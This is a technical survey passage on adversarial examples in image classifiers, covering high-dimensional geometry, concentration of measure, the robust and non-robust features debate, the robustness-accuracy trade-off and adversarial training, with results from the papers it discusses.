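A network can also misclassify inputs drawn from its training distribution, but so rarely that no ordinary test reveals the errors. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial problem in which such errors lie close to almost every input. They suspected that adversarial examples result from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, whereas most earlier explanations involved a flaw in the networks or their training.

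### Two spheres

Each input is a point in a space of 500 dimensions. Half of the points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, and half over a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The network has to classify each point by which sphere it is on. A rule that compares the point's distance from the centre with 1.15 never makes a mistake.

The researchers trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons on 50 million points. It made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. They then searched for errors by repeatedly moving a point in the direction that raised the loss and rescaling it to its original length, so that it stayed on its sphere and kept its true label. From random starting points on the inner sphere, the nearest errors they found were 0.18 away on average. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, no two were closer together than 1.25.

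The classifier $\mathrm{sign}(x_1 + 10x_2)$ in the first section misclassified only points off the data manifold, so that example cannot explain the errors here, which lie on the manifold.

Cross-sections through the centre show how 20 million test points could miss the network's errors. In a plane spanned by two random directions, the network's boundary is close to a circle midway between the spheres, which is correct. But the network misclassifies the entire outer circle in a plane spanned by two directions that the search found. Such planes take up a vanishingly small part of the space. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors, although this doesn't prove that there are none.

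A simpler network makes the cause easier to see. Its hidden neurons square their weighted sums, and after a suitable rotation of the axes it assigns a point $z$ to the outer sphere if

$$\alpha_1 z_1^2 + \alpha_2 z_2^2 + \dots + \alpha_{500}\,z_{500}^2 > 1.$$

The classifier is right about every point only if every coefficient lies between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. When training had an unlimited supply of examples, all the coefficients ended up in this range. With a million examples, 325 of the 500 fell outside it, yet Gilmer and colleagues estimated an error rate of only $10^{-20}$.

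Suppose half of the coefficients are 0.4 and the other half 1.2, so that all 500 are wrong. The squared length of a random point on the inner sphere splits almost equally between the two halves, so the sum is close to the average, 0.8, and the answer is correct. Fewer than one random point in $10^{15}$ gets the wrong answer. But if three quarters of the squared length falls on the coefficients of 1.2, the sum reaches $0.25 \times 0.4 + 0.75 \times 1.2 = 1$. A typical point can reach this sum through a 15° rotation about the centre, which moves it only 0.26.

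Minimising the average loss does little to correct such coefficients. When Gilmer and colleagues started this network from a perfect solution and continued training, the average loss kept falling, but within 1,000 steps they could find errors again. The loss can fall as the network becomes more confident on typical points, even if it gets a few extremely rare points wrong.

### Most of a sphere is near its equator

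The squared coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1 add up to 1. With $n$ coordinates, each square is $1/n$ on average, so a typical coordinate is about $1/\sqrt n$. Whichever direction we call north, the height of a random point above the equator is one such coordinate, so it is usually tiny when $n$ is large.

On a globe, where $n = 3$, 10% of the surface lies within 0.1 of the equator's plane. In 500 dimensions, the share is about 97.5%. In 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 photograph, all but about 3 parts in 100 million of the surface lies that close. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure.

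Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong. The errors are as far as possible from the other points, on average, if they form a round cap about one pole. In 500 dimensions, a cap that holds 1% of the sphere reaches down to a height of 0.10, and nearly all the other points are near the equator just below it. The average distance to the nearest error is therefore about 0.10, and any other arrangement makes it smaller. In general, if the classifier gets a share $\mu$ of the sphere wrong, the average distance is at most about

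$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a fixed error rate, the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. Lowering the error rate helps only slowly. To double the distance from 0.10 to 0.21 in 500 dimensions, the error rate has to fall from 1% to fewer than 2 in a million.

Gilmer and colleagues compared this bound with 60 trained networks. The networks had three designs, including one with eight layers and 29 million weights, and were trained on sets of various sizes. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the nearest errors were about as far away as the bound allows. The boundaries were thus close to the best possible for the number of errors the networks made, so on this problem a network can become much more robust only by making fewer errors. Most misclassified points are also close to correctly classified ones, so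 there may be no property that distinguishes an adversarial example from an ordinary error.

The bound applies only to classifiers that make errors. The rule that compares a point's distance from the centre with 1.15 makes none, and its decision boundary is 0.15 from each sphere in any number of dimensions. High dimension explains why even rare errors lie close to most points, but it doesn't explain why a trained network makes errors at all.

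### Theorems about every classifier

In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) asked what geometry implies for any classifier. They treat an image with $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1 as a point in an $n$-dimensional cube, which the classifier divides into one region for each label. Suppose the region for one class fills at most half of the cube, and the allowed change to an image has L2 norm $\varepsilon$.

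1. The other labels fill at least half of the cube.
2. Almost all of the cube lies within $\varepsilon$ of any set that fills half of it. The part that lies farther away has a volume of at most $e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}/(2\pi\varepsilon)$.
3. An image of the class is safe only if it lies in this remaining part.

Let $U$ be the highest density that images of this class reach anywhere in the cube, relative to an even spread. A random image of the class is then misclassified, or lies within $\varepsilon$ of a different label, with a probability of at least

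$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

If the images are spread evenly, $U = 1$, and with $\varepsilon = 1$ the probability is at least 99.97%. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, an L2 norm of 1 amounts to changing each value by less than five of the 255 brightness steps. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises similar results by Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues and by Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues. Both groups show that dividing a high-dimensional sphere, ball or cube into a few sizeable parts leaves most points close to another part.

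The strength of the bound depends on $U$, and real photographs are far from evenly spread. Suppose a class used only half of each pixel's range but filled that half evenly. With 3,072 values, $U$ would be $2^{3072}$, and the bound would guarantee nothing until $\varepsilon$ reached about 18, when two completely random images are only about 23 apart. Real photographs are much more concentrated than the images in this example, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. If they lie exactly on a low-dimensional manifold, $U$ is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues reply that one can add a little random noise to every image first. This gives the class a positive volume, but its density may still be enormous.

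Shafahi and colleagues accept that the number of dimensions does not by itself determine how vulnerable a network is. Repeating each pixel of an MNIST digit in a square block multiplies the dimensions without making the problem harder, as Tanay and Griffin had argued. When Shafahi and colleagues compared digits enlarged in this way to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 values, the networks trained on photographs were far easier to fool. They attribute this to the greater variety of the photographs, which lowers $U$. They call their title's question, "Are adversarial examples inevitable?", "ill-posed", because every classification problem has some limit on robustness, which depends on the data, the strength of the attacker and how one measures changes to the input. Nobody can calculate this limit for natural images, because their exact distribution is unknown.

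Human vision provides another objection. The theorem applies to every way of labelling images, including a person's. If the distribution of photographs forced classes to lie within a tiny step of each other, people would also see a different class within that step. But Salvatore and colleagues point out that the changes that fool networks do not fool people. There must therefore be a much more robust way to divide the images than the networks', though this doesn't tell us how to learn it from examples.

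Gilmer and colleagues found a similar gap on MNIST. They constructed a set of errors with a flat boundary. The set contained 1% of the digits and was 6.59 away from a digit on average. A convolutional network that got 0.7% of the digits wrong had errors only 1.3 away. No trained network produced the constructed set, so it shows only that the geometry of the digits allows much more robustness at the same error rate. Adversarial training had already made networks more robust without reducing their test error. The close link between error rate and robustness on the spheres therefore does not carry over to images.

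### Why random noise seldom finds the errors

Concentration of measure puts errors close to typical points, but it also makes them hard to find with random tests, because a random change hardly moves an image in any one direction. In 3,072 dimensions, the component of a random change towards the nearest boundary is typically 1/55 of the change's length.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, proved that a random change's probability of crossing a nearby flat boundary falls exponentially with the number of dimensions. They also tested random changes on each image for which they had found an adversarial change that fooled the classifier. They tried 2,000 random changes per image, of up to 2, 5 or 10 times the length of the smallest adversarial change they had found. The table gives the share of these images for which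 at least one of the 2,000 random changes fooled the classifier.

| Images | Fooled by an adversarial change | Of these, fooled by noise: 2 times | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| Traffic signs | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50) | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |

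The first three rows are medians over networks that each distinguished only two classes. The ImageNet network had 1,000 classes and about fifty times as many input values as the CIFAR-10 networks. Noise ten times as long as the adversarial change hardly ever fooled it.

The flat-boundary theory explains why noise rarely fools the networks, but it predicts that noise should fool them even less often than it does. If the only boundary near a CIFAR-10 image were flat, a random change five times as long as the distance to that boundary would cross it with probability below $10^{-27}$. Noise of up to that length fooled the networks on 2.57% of the images, so the boundaries must bend, or other boundaries must lie nearby in other directions.

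Testing a network with noise can therefore make it seem much safer than it is. On CIFAR-10, Sutton and colleagues found that even strong noise in training barely reduced the number of images on which they could fool the network, and substantially lowered its accuracy.

### Measuring a class region

Fragile and robust networks classify the same space of images, so the dimension of that space cannot explain why they differ in robustness. Salvatore and colleagues instead study the region of the space that a network assigns to each class. They call this region a perceptual manifold and define it as all inputs that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence.

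To sample a region, they start from an image of pure random noise, with every value drawn evenly between 0 and 1. They repeatedly change it in the direction that raises the probability of the chosen class, clipping any values that leave the permitted range, and stop when the probability passes 90%. From up to a million such samples, they calculate the variance $\lambda_j$ along each principal direction and combine these into the participation ratio,

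$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

If the samples vary equally in $k$ directions and not at all in the others, $d$ is $k$. If the variances in three directions are 100, 1 and 1, $d$ is only 1.04, because nearly all the variation is in one direction.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy, the participation ratio of the class regions was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for photographs of a single class. A second estimate of dimension, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, was at least 500 for the network's regions and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the network confidently classifies exponentially more images as cats than people do, and that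 a region filling so much of the space must pass close to every image.

In both robust and ordinary networks, every class region has the full 3,072 dimensions. It extends at least a little way in every direction, because a small enough change to an image with 95% confidence leaves the confidence above 90%. The participation ratio instead measures how evenly the samples spread over those directions. The figure for photographs also underestimates the figure for people, who recognise cats in drawings and in grainy pictures that no collection of photographs contains.

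The same measurement on CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text, gave similar results. Salvatore and colleagues counted an image as part of a text's region if it scored at least 0.6. This threshold was unusually strict. Real photographs score only about 0.3 on short descriptions, and white noise about 0.25, so the regions leave out most ordinary photographs of the thing described. For texts such as "a photo of a bedroom", the participation ratio was over 135,000. It was about the same for a control string of random letters, so the size of the region does not depend on what the text means. All the samples looked like noise.

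Salvatore and colleagues expect that language models are similar and that exponentially many nonsensical texts lead to any given next word, but they did not measure this.

### From dimension to distance

To link dimension to vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues replace the class region with an ellipsoid of $d$ dimensions, placed at random in the cube of $D$ dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to it is approximately

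$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R\Big\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's half-axes. The 6 appears because two random pixel values differ by a squared amount of 1/6 on average. In each of the $D-d$ directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, one has to cover that whole difference. In the other $d$ directions together, the image is about $\sqrt{d/6}$ from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers $R$ of that distance.

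They drew the half-axes from the range 6 to 30, which makes $R$ about 19.3. With $D = 3072$, the squared distance is 509 for a 20-dimensional ellipsoid, 256 for one with 1,536 dimensions and 11 for one with all 3,072. Their simulation gave about 50 for the 3,072-dimensional ellipsoid.

The model shows whether distance should rise or fall with dimension, but it is too crude to explain adversarial examples. Squared distances of 11 and 50 correspond to L2 norms of 3.3 and 7.1. The usual limit on CIFAR-10, a change of 8 out of 255 brightness steps per value, allows an L2 norm of at most 1.7. An attacker within that limit typically could not reach even the full-dimensional ellipsoid.

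Salvatore and colleagues then tested the prediction on 18 CIFAR-10 networks that varied widely in robustness. Networks with higher robust accuracy had class regions with lower participation ratios, down to about 250 for the most robust networks. As the participation ratio fell, the squared distance from random noise to a region rose from nearly zero to about 600. In one network with a robust accuracy of 71.07%, the regions for horse, dog and deer had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80, and some samples from them looked like those animals. Samples from regions with high participation ratios looked like static. Even the lowest participation ratios were well above that of photographs, which is about 10.

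### What the noise contributes

All the samples began as random noise, which may account for much of the measured dimension. A million unaltered noise images would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the 3,060 measured for the standard network. A tiny change to an image is enough to make such a network confident, so the samples end up almost where they started and keep the even spread of the noise. The figure is therefore weak evidence about the shape of the whole region. It does confirm that a short step leads from almost any noise image to one that the network confidently assigns to whichever class the experimenter chooses.

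The control with random letters doesn't rule out an effect of starting from noise, because that would inflate the figure for a meaningless text as much as for a meaningful one. The results for robust networks are better evidence. Samples that started from the same images had a participation ratio of about 250 in those networks, so the starting point alone doesn't determine the outcome. But those samples also moved much farther, which gave them more opportunity to lose the variety of the noise. Longer paths tend to produce both larger distances and lower dimensions, so part of the correlation between distance and dimension may come from the method.

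Salvatore and colleagues also measured distances from photographs. These were slightly shorter than the distances from noise and closely followed them across networks. That supports the claim that class regions lie close to real images in fragile networks and farther away in robust ones. The natural way to check the claim about dimension would be to start the sampling from photographs and recalculate the participation ratio.

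A correlation across 18 networks also does not show that high dimension causes fragility. Adversarial training, the dominant way of making networks robust, pushes class boundaries away from the training images. This could both raise robust accuracy and lower the dimension of the class regions, without either causing the other. Salvatore and colleagues point out that nobody had trained these networks to have low-dimensional regions, and they propose the ellipsoid as the causal link. They also suggest that other training methods could reduce the dimension directly. If doing so improved robustness, that would be much stronger evidence of causation.

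### The boundary around photographs

Paiton and colleagues avoided the problem of the starting point by measuring outwards from photographs. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they looked for the shortest change that altered the network's answer, then the shortest such change perpendicular to the first, then one perpendicular to both, and so on until they had 50. The table gives the estimated accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks when each image may move a given distance along the first or the tenth direction.

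| L2 norm of the change | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 95.25% | 90.83% | 90.83% |
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 83.82% | 86.29% | 90.83% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 10.48% | 79.93% | 90.83% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.33% | 73.57% |

A change of 0.5 along any one of the first ten directions was enough to fool the ordinarily trained network on every image. Such a change averages little more than two brightness steps per value. The changes were hard to see even along the fiftieth direction.

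Paiton and colleagues also tried random combinations of the directions. The average distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they included more directions, though in some cases the boundary was considerably farther away between two directions than along either one. These averages probably understate the distance somewhat, because they leave out every combination for which the boundary lay beyond the permitted pixel values. For the ordinary network, that was up to 60% of the combinations.

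The results are evidence against the idea that errors occur in isolated pockets, but they cannot confirm a figure like 3,060 because the researchers stopped at 50 directions. On MNIST, the researchers found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the digits.

They also measured how strongly the boundary bends. Its curvature in a given direction is one divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best, so a flat boundary has a curvature of zero. Measuring curvature requires a smooth boundary, so they trained networks with a smooth activation function instead of the ReLU. The boundary bent more between a photograph and its adversarial examples than between two photographs of different classes. It also bent more along the directions of their search than along random ones. In networks with ordinary training, it tended to curve away from the photograph.

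Adversarial training made the boundary more distant and also flatter, especially close to the photographs. This is compatible with the 2014 explanation that linear behaviour makes networks fragile. A linear classifier's boundary is perfectly flat, but it can be at any distance from an image, and that distance determines how small a change can cross it. Replacing ResNet-50 with a much larger network, WideResNet-70, affected both distance and curvature far less than changing the training method did.

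## From 2019: patterns that predict well but break easily

Measurements show that class boundaries lie close to photographs, but they don't explain why, or why separately trained networks share so many errors. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attributed both to the data. They argued that photographs contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help identify the class, even in new photographs. Training rewards anything that predicts the label, so networks learn these patterns too, and a tiny change to the image can reverse them. If they are right, some of the patterns that make networks accurate also make them vulnerable to adversarial inputs.

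### Useful and robust features

Take a problem with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. Its usefulness is its correlation with the label,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big].$$

Its robust usefulness is the correlation that remains after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image:

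$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big].$$

A feature is useful if it correlates positively with the correct class, and robust if that correlation stays positive when an attacker alters the input. An attacker can push the correlation of a useful, non-robust feature below zero, so that it points to the wrong class.

In the first section's example, half the data lie at (0.5, 0) with label +1 and half at (−0.5, 0) with label −1. The feature $2x_1$ equals the label on every example, so its usefulness is 1. A change with an L2 norm of 0.06 can lower this only to 0.88, so the feature is robust. The feature $2x_1 + 20x_2$ also equals the label on every example, but a change of the same size can lower its usefulness to −0.21, so it is not robust. Ordinary training measures the loss only on unaltered examples, where the two features are equal, so the loss doesn't favour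 either one.

This example also shows a weakness in the definition. Since $x_2$ is always zero, it carries no information, and $2x_1 + 20x_2$ is useful only because it contains $x_1$. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) pointed out that mixing a robust feature with a useless one can produce a "non-robust feature" in this way. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) called the definition vacuous, because every robust feature has a fragile counterpart with the same values on all the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition is too broad. Their experiments test the narrower claim that the fragile patterns are useful on their own.

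### Removing the fragile patterns

In one experiment, they tried to remove the fragile patterns from the CIFAR-10 photographs. They first trained a network adversarially, altering the images by up to 0.5 in L2 norm. Then, to replace each training photograph, they took another at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps so that the network's last hidden layer responded to it almost as it did to the original. They gave the replacement the original's label. Any pattern that the network does not use should stay roughly as it was in the random starting photograph, and so have no connection with the label.

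They trained a new network on these replacements in the ordinary way and tested it on real photographs. For comparison, they made a second set of replacements using an ordinary network instead of the adversarially trained one.

| Training method and images | Accuracy, unaltered | Changes up to 0.25 | Changes up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, photographs | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Adversarial, photographs | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
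| Ordinary, replacements made with the adversarially trained network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, replacements made with the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |

The network in the third row was trained without adversarial examples, yet it withstood changes of 0.25 on nearly half the test photographs. Attacks with up to 2,500 steps hardly lowered this figure. Ordinary training can therefore produce a fairly robust network if the data are different, which is hard to reconcile with any explanation of vulnerability based only on the architecture or gradient descent. However, an adversarially trained network had determined what to keep in each training image, and most of that network's own resistance to changes of 0.5 did not carry over.

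### Learning from labels that look wrong

The other experiment did the reverse and left only the fragile patterns to learn from. Ilyas and colleagues picked a target class for each photograph, altered the photograph until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and then labelled it with that class. The change had an L2 norm of at most 0.5, or about two brightness steps per pixel value. In one version they picked the target at random. In the other they always took the next class on the list, so every bird was labelled a cat and every deer a dog. To a person, the altered photographs look like untouched ones with the wrong labels.

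They trained new networks on these images and tested them on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. They repeated this with nine groups of animals from ImageNet, such as dogs and birds, limiting the L2 norm of each alteration to 3.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

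Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11% on the animals if the groups are equally common. Networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels, without such alterations, stayed at about 10%.

The last row is the most surprising, because training had shown these networks birds labelled "cat". A network that relied on visible shapes would call every bird a cat and get nothing right. The only training images labelled "bird" showed airplanes, cars or whatever else preceded birds on the list, with alterations too small to see. If those alterations had exploited only quirks of the network they were designed to fool, the new networks would have learned a cue that real birds don't have. But they recognised many real birds, so the cue must be present in ordinary photographs of birds, and it often outweighed the shape.

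This is evidence against Tanay and Griffin's conjecture that adversarial examples in deep networks come from overfitting, at least as a complete explanation. A pattern that a network picked up by accident from its training sample would not help another network classify new photographs.

It may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If the fragile patterns are in the data, networks trained on different samples will learn many of the same ones, and a change that reverses such a pattern will fool all of them. That would explain why digits altered to fool one network in 2013 also fooled others trained on different digits. Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by training five architectures on images altered to push a ResNet-50 towards the next class. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 also fooled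 a normally trained network of that architecture.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to comment. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that the commenters reproduced many of the results, with no failed attempts. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, who had both been sceptical, succeeded with their own code. The dispute was therefore about what the results mean.

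The altered images might still have contained faint traces of robust features. When the target class is random, visible colours and shapes have no connection with the label, so even a slight shift towards the target's usual colours makes colour a clue to the label. To measure this effect, Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier that could use only ten robust features. Its accuracy on real photographs was 23.5% after training on the random version, but only 6.81%, worse than guessing, after training on the version with the next class. The 43.7% accuracy from the next-class version is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3% from the random version.

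Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from mislabelled photographs without the alterations. He trained a network briefly, to an accuracy of 63.1%, and used it to label its own training photographs. He then kept only the 18,768 it mislabelled. A new network trained only on these unaltered photographs and their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. In his view, the labels pass on what the first network had learned, a process called distillation.

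Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that Wallace's result agrees with their explanation. When a network labels a horse on grass as a frog, a new network trained on that label learns to associate green backgrounds with frogs. This association helps the new network only because it holds in real photographs. This seems a fair answer, but Wallace's result shows that learning from wrong labels is not enough to prove that the patterns learned are invisible. The patterns in the relabelling experiment are invisible because the experiment limited how much each image could be changed.

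Nakkiran found adversarial examples that do not fit the explanation. He suspected that the usual attacks pick up real features on the way. Airplanes often appear against blue sky, for instance, so following the gradient from "dog" to "airplane" may make a picture slightly bluer. To avoid this, he trained ten other networks, $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$, and searched for a change that fooled the target network $f$ but none of the ten. With the true class $y$ and the chosen wrong class $t$, he minimised

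$$\mathrm{loss}(f, x+\delta, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \mathrm{loss}(f_i, x+\delta, y).$$

The table compares the two kinds of change on CIFAR-10 at an L2 limit of 2.5. The last two rows come from repeating the relabelling experiment with each kind of change, always using the next class as the label.

| | Usual attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.9% | 99.3% |
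| Fools a newly trained network | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| Network trained on the altered images gives the true class | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| The same network gives the next class | 27.3% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's changes fooled their target network just as reliably, but they hardly ever transferred to other networks. A new network trained on them learned nothing useful from the changes. It learned the visible shapes, and so classified most birds as cats. How much a network learns from the shapes and how much from the changes also depends on the attack. With a max-norm limit of 8/255, a network trained on the usual adversarial images predicted the next class 40.4% of the time and the true class 23.7% of the time.

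He also built a problem in which the data contain no fragile pattern. The images are entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values run from −1 (black) to 1 (white), and a rule based on average brightness withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to change its answer for almost every test image. The network had still been robust after a single pass through the data, before it memorised the wrong labels.

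Both kinds of adversarial example therefore exist. Engstrom and colleagues say they never denied this. They claimed only that removing such faults will not be enough as long as networks also learn useful but fragile patterns. Nakkiran's results strengthen the connection with transfer, since the changes that don't transfer between networks are also the ones from which networks learn nothing. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds and calls those without useful features "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights.

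### Real patterns or artefacts

A pattern can predict the class of new photographs without being a property of the things photographed. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020) that the debate had overlooked this possibility. An artefact is a regular pattern that arises from the way an instrument processes a signal. It is neither random noise nor part of the original signal.

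His closest comparison is the Gibbs phenomenon. If one adds up smooth waves to approximate a signal with abrupt jumps, the sum overshoots at each jump. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but never removes it. The overshoot is useful because it reliably marks where the signal jumps, but it is wrong as a reading of the signal's value. Non-robust features could similarly be products of how networks process images.

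They could also be real patterns that people don't perceive. Many animals have four types of colour receptor where most people have three, and they see contrasts in bird plumage that looks uniform to us. Buckner thinks this is plausible too, especially where networks outperform experts, as in predicting how proteins fold. In that case, a scientist who rejected every pattern that people can't grasp might miss discoveries.

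He suggests checking whether the same feature appears under many methods, because an artefact of one method is less likely to turn up in the others. By this standard, the agreement among five architectures is some evidence that the patterns are real, but networks of similar design could share an artefact.

People may also be able to recognise some of these patterns. Buckner describes a study by Zhou and Firestone in which people saw adversarial images and guessed how a machine would label them. Their guesses were right far more often than chance would predict. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that non-robust features respond to small patterns that usually occur with larger, recognisable ones. If so, an attacker could alter the small pattern without changing the large one.

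### One reliable input and ten thousand weak ones

If fragile patterns are useful, a network that stops using them should become less accurate. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) had already proved this for an artificial problem. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input $x_1$ equals the label with probability $p = 0.95$ and otherwise has the opposite sign. Each of $d$ further inputs is $\eta y$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

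Let $d$ be 10,000 and $\eta$ be 0.03. The sign of a single weak input is right only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise to 0.01, so the average typically lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign is right 99.87% of the time. A classifier trained for high accuracy should therefore rely on the weak inputs.

An attacker who can change every input by up to 0.06 hardly affects $x_1$, but can move the centre of each weak input from 0.03 to −0.03 when the label is +1, and from −0.03 to 0.03 when it is −1. The average is then right only 0.13% of the time. A classifier that uses $x_1$ alone is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

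No cleverer combination avoids the conflict. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with an accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta = 19\,\delta.$$

A classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack. If its accuracy on unaltered inputs is 96%, that limit rises to 76%.

An attacked input with the label +1 usually has $x_1$ = +1 and weak inputs that point to −1. An unaltered input with the label −1 looks the same when its $x_1$ is wrong, and an accurate classifier must classify it as −1. Such mixed inputs make up only 5% of the unaltered data but 95% of the attacked data. A classifier can therefore gain accuracy under attack only by making errors on unaltered inputs, and each percentage point of error allows at most 19 points of accuracy under attack. More training data would not help,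 because this bound holds even for a classifier designed with full knowledge of the distribution.

There is some sign of a similar conflict among real networks. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and fitted a formula to the distance at which attacks succeeded, measured in the max norm:

$$\text{distance} \;\propto\; 4.3\,\ln(1-\text{accuracy}) + 8.5.$$

By this formula, raising accuracy from 60% to 80% reduces the distance by about two thirds. But the networks also differed in design, so accuracy may not have caused the difference in distance.

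The theorem depends on a problem that no classifier can solve both accurately and robustly, but people seem to do both with photographs. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on certain benchmarks, possibly because they don't respond to the brittle features. Ilyas and colleagues describe a problem that has non-robust features but can still be solved by a perfectly accurate and robust classifier, although ordinary training fails to find it. Giving up fragile patterns therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy in every case, and nobody has shown how much of the accuracy loss on photographs is unavoidable.

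### Training against the worst case

The adversarial training of 2014 altered each example with a single step along the sign of the gradient. Aleksander Madry and colleagues later made the worst possible change itself the basis of training. In the form that Tsipras and colleagues give, the aim is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{loss}(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big],$$

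where $\theta$ stands for the weights and the average runs over the training examples. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem. Training solves it approximately by projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the image in the direction that raises the loss and, whenever the total change exceeds $\varepsilon$, pulls it back to the limit. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered images. After each update of the weights the old changes are no longer the worst, so the search starts again. With the seven steps that Ilyas and colleagues used, each update needs about eight backpropagation passes instead of one.

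They also analysed what this does to the weights when the points in each class are normally distributed. Their model explains why the first section's classifier, $\mathrm{sign}(x_1 + 10x_2)$, has a coefficient of 10. Suppose $x_1$ is $y$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and $x_2$ is $0.1y$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The sign of either input alone is right 84% of the time. The best classifier weights each input by its mean divided by its variance, which gives 1 for $x_1$ and $0.1/0.01 = 10$ for $x_2$. It is right 92% of the time, but a change with an L2 norm of 0.2, nearly all of it in $x_2$, reduces its accuracy to 50%.

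In a slightly simplified version of the problem, Ilyas and colleagues proved that adversarial training leaves the means as they are but replaces each variance $s$ with

$$\frac{s}{2} + \frac1\lambda + \sqrt{\frac{s}{\lambda} + \frac{s^2}{4}},$$

where $\lambda$ becomes smaller as the allowed change grows. If $\lambda$ is 10, for example, the variances rise from 1 to 1.19 and from 0.01 to 0.137, and the weight of $x_2$ falls from ten times that of $x_1$ to slightly less than that of $x_1$. The classifier is then right 86% of the time on unaltered points and 79% of the time after a change of 0.2. It treats the precise but small signal in $x_2$ as much noisier than it really is.

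On CIFAR-10, adversarial training likewise lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on unaltered photographs by more than four percentage points, whereas in 2014 it had improved accuracy on new digits. Tsipras and colleagues also found an improvement when there were few training examples, most clearly on MNIST, and explained it as the usual benefit of adding altered copies to a small training set. As they added more examples, the improvement shrank, and then adversarial training began to reduce accuracy.

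### Why robustness needs more data

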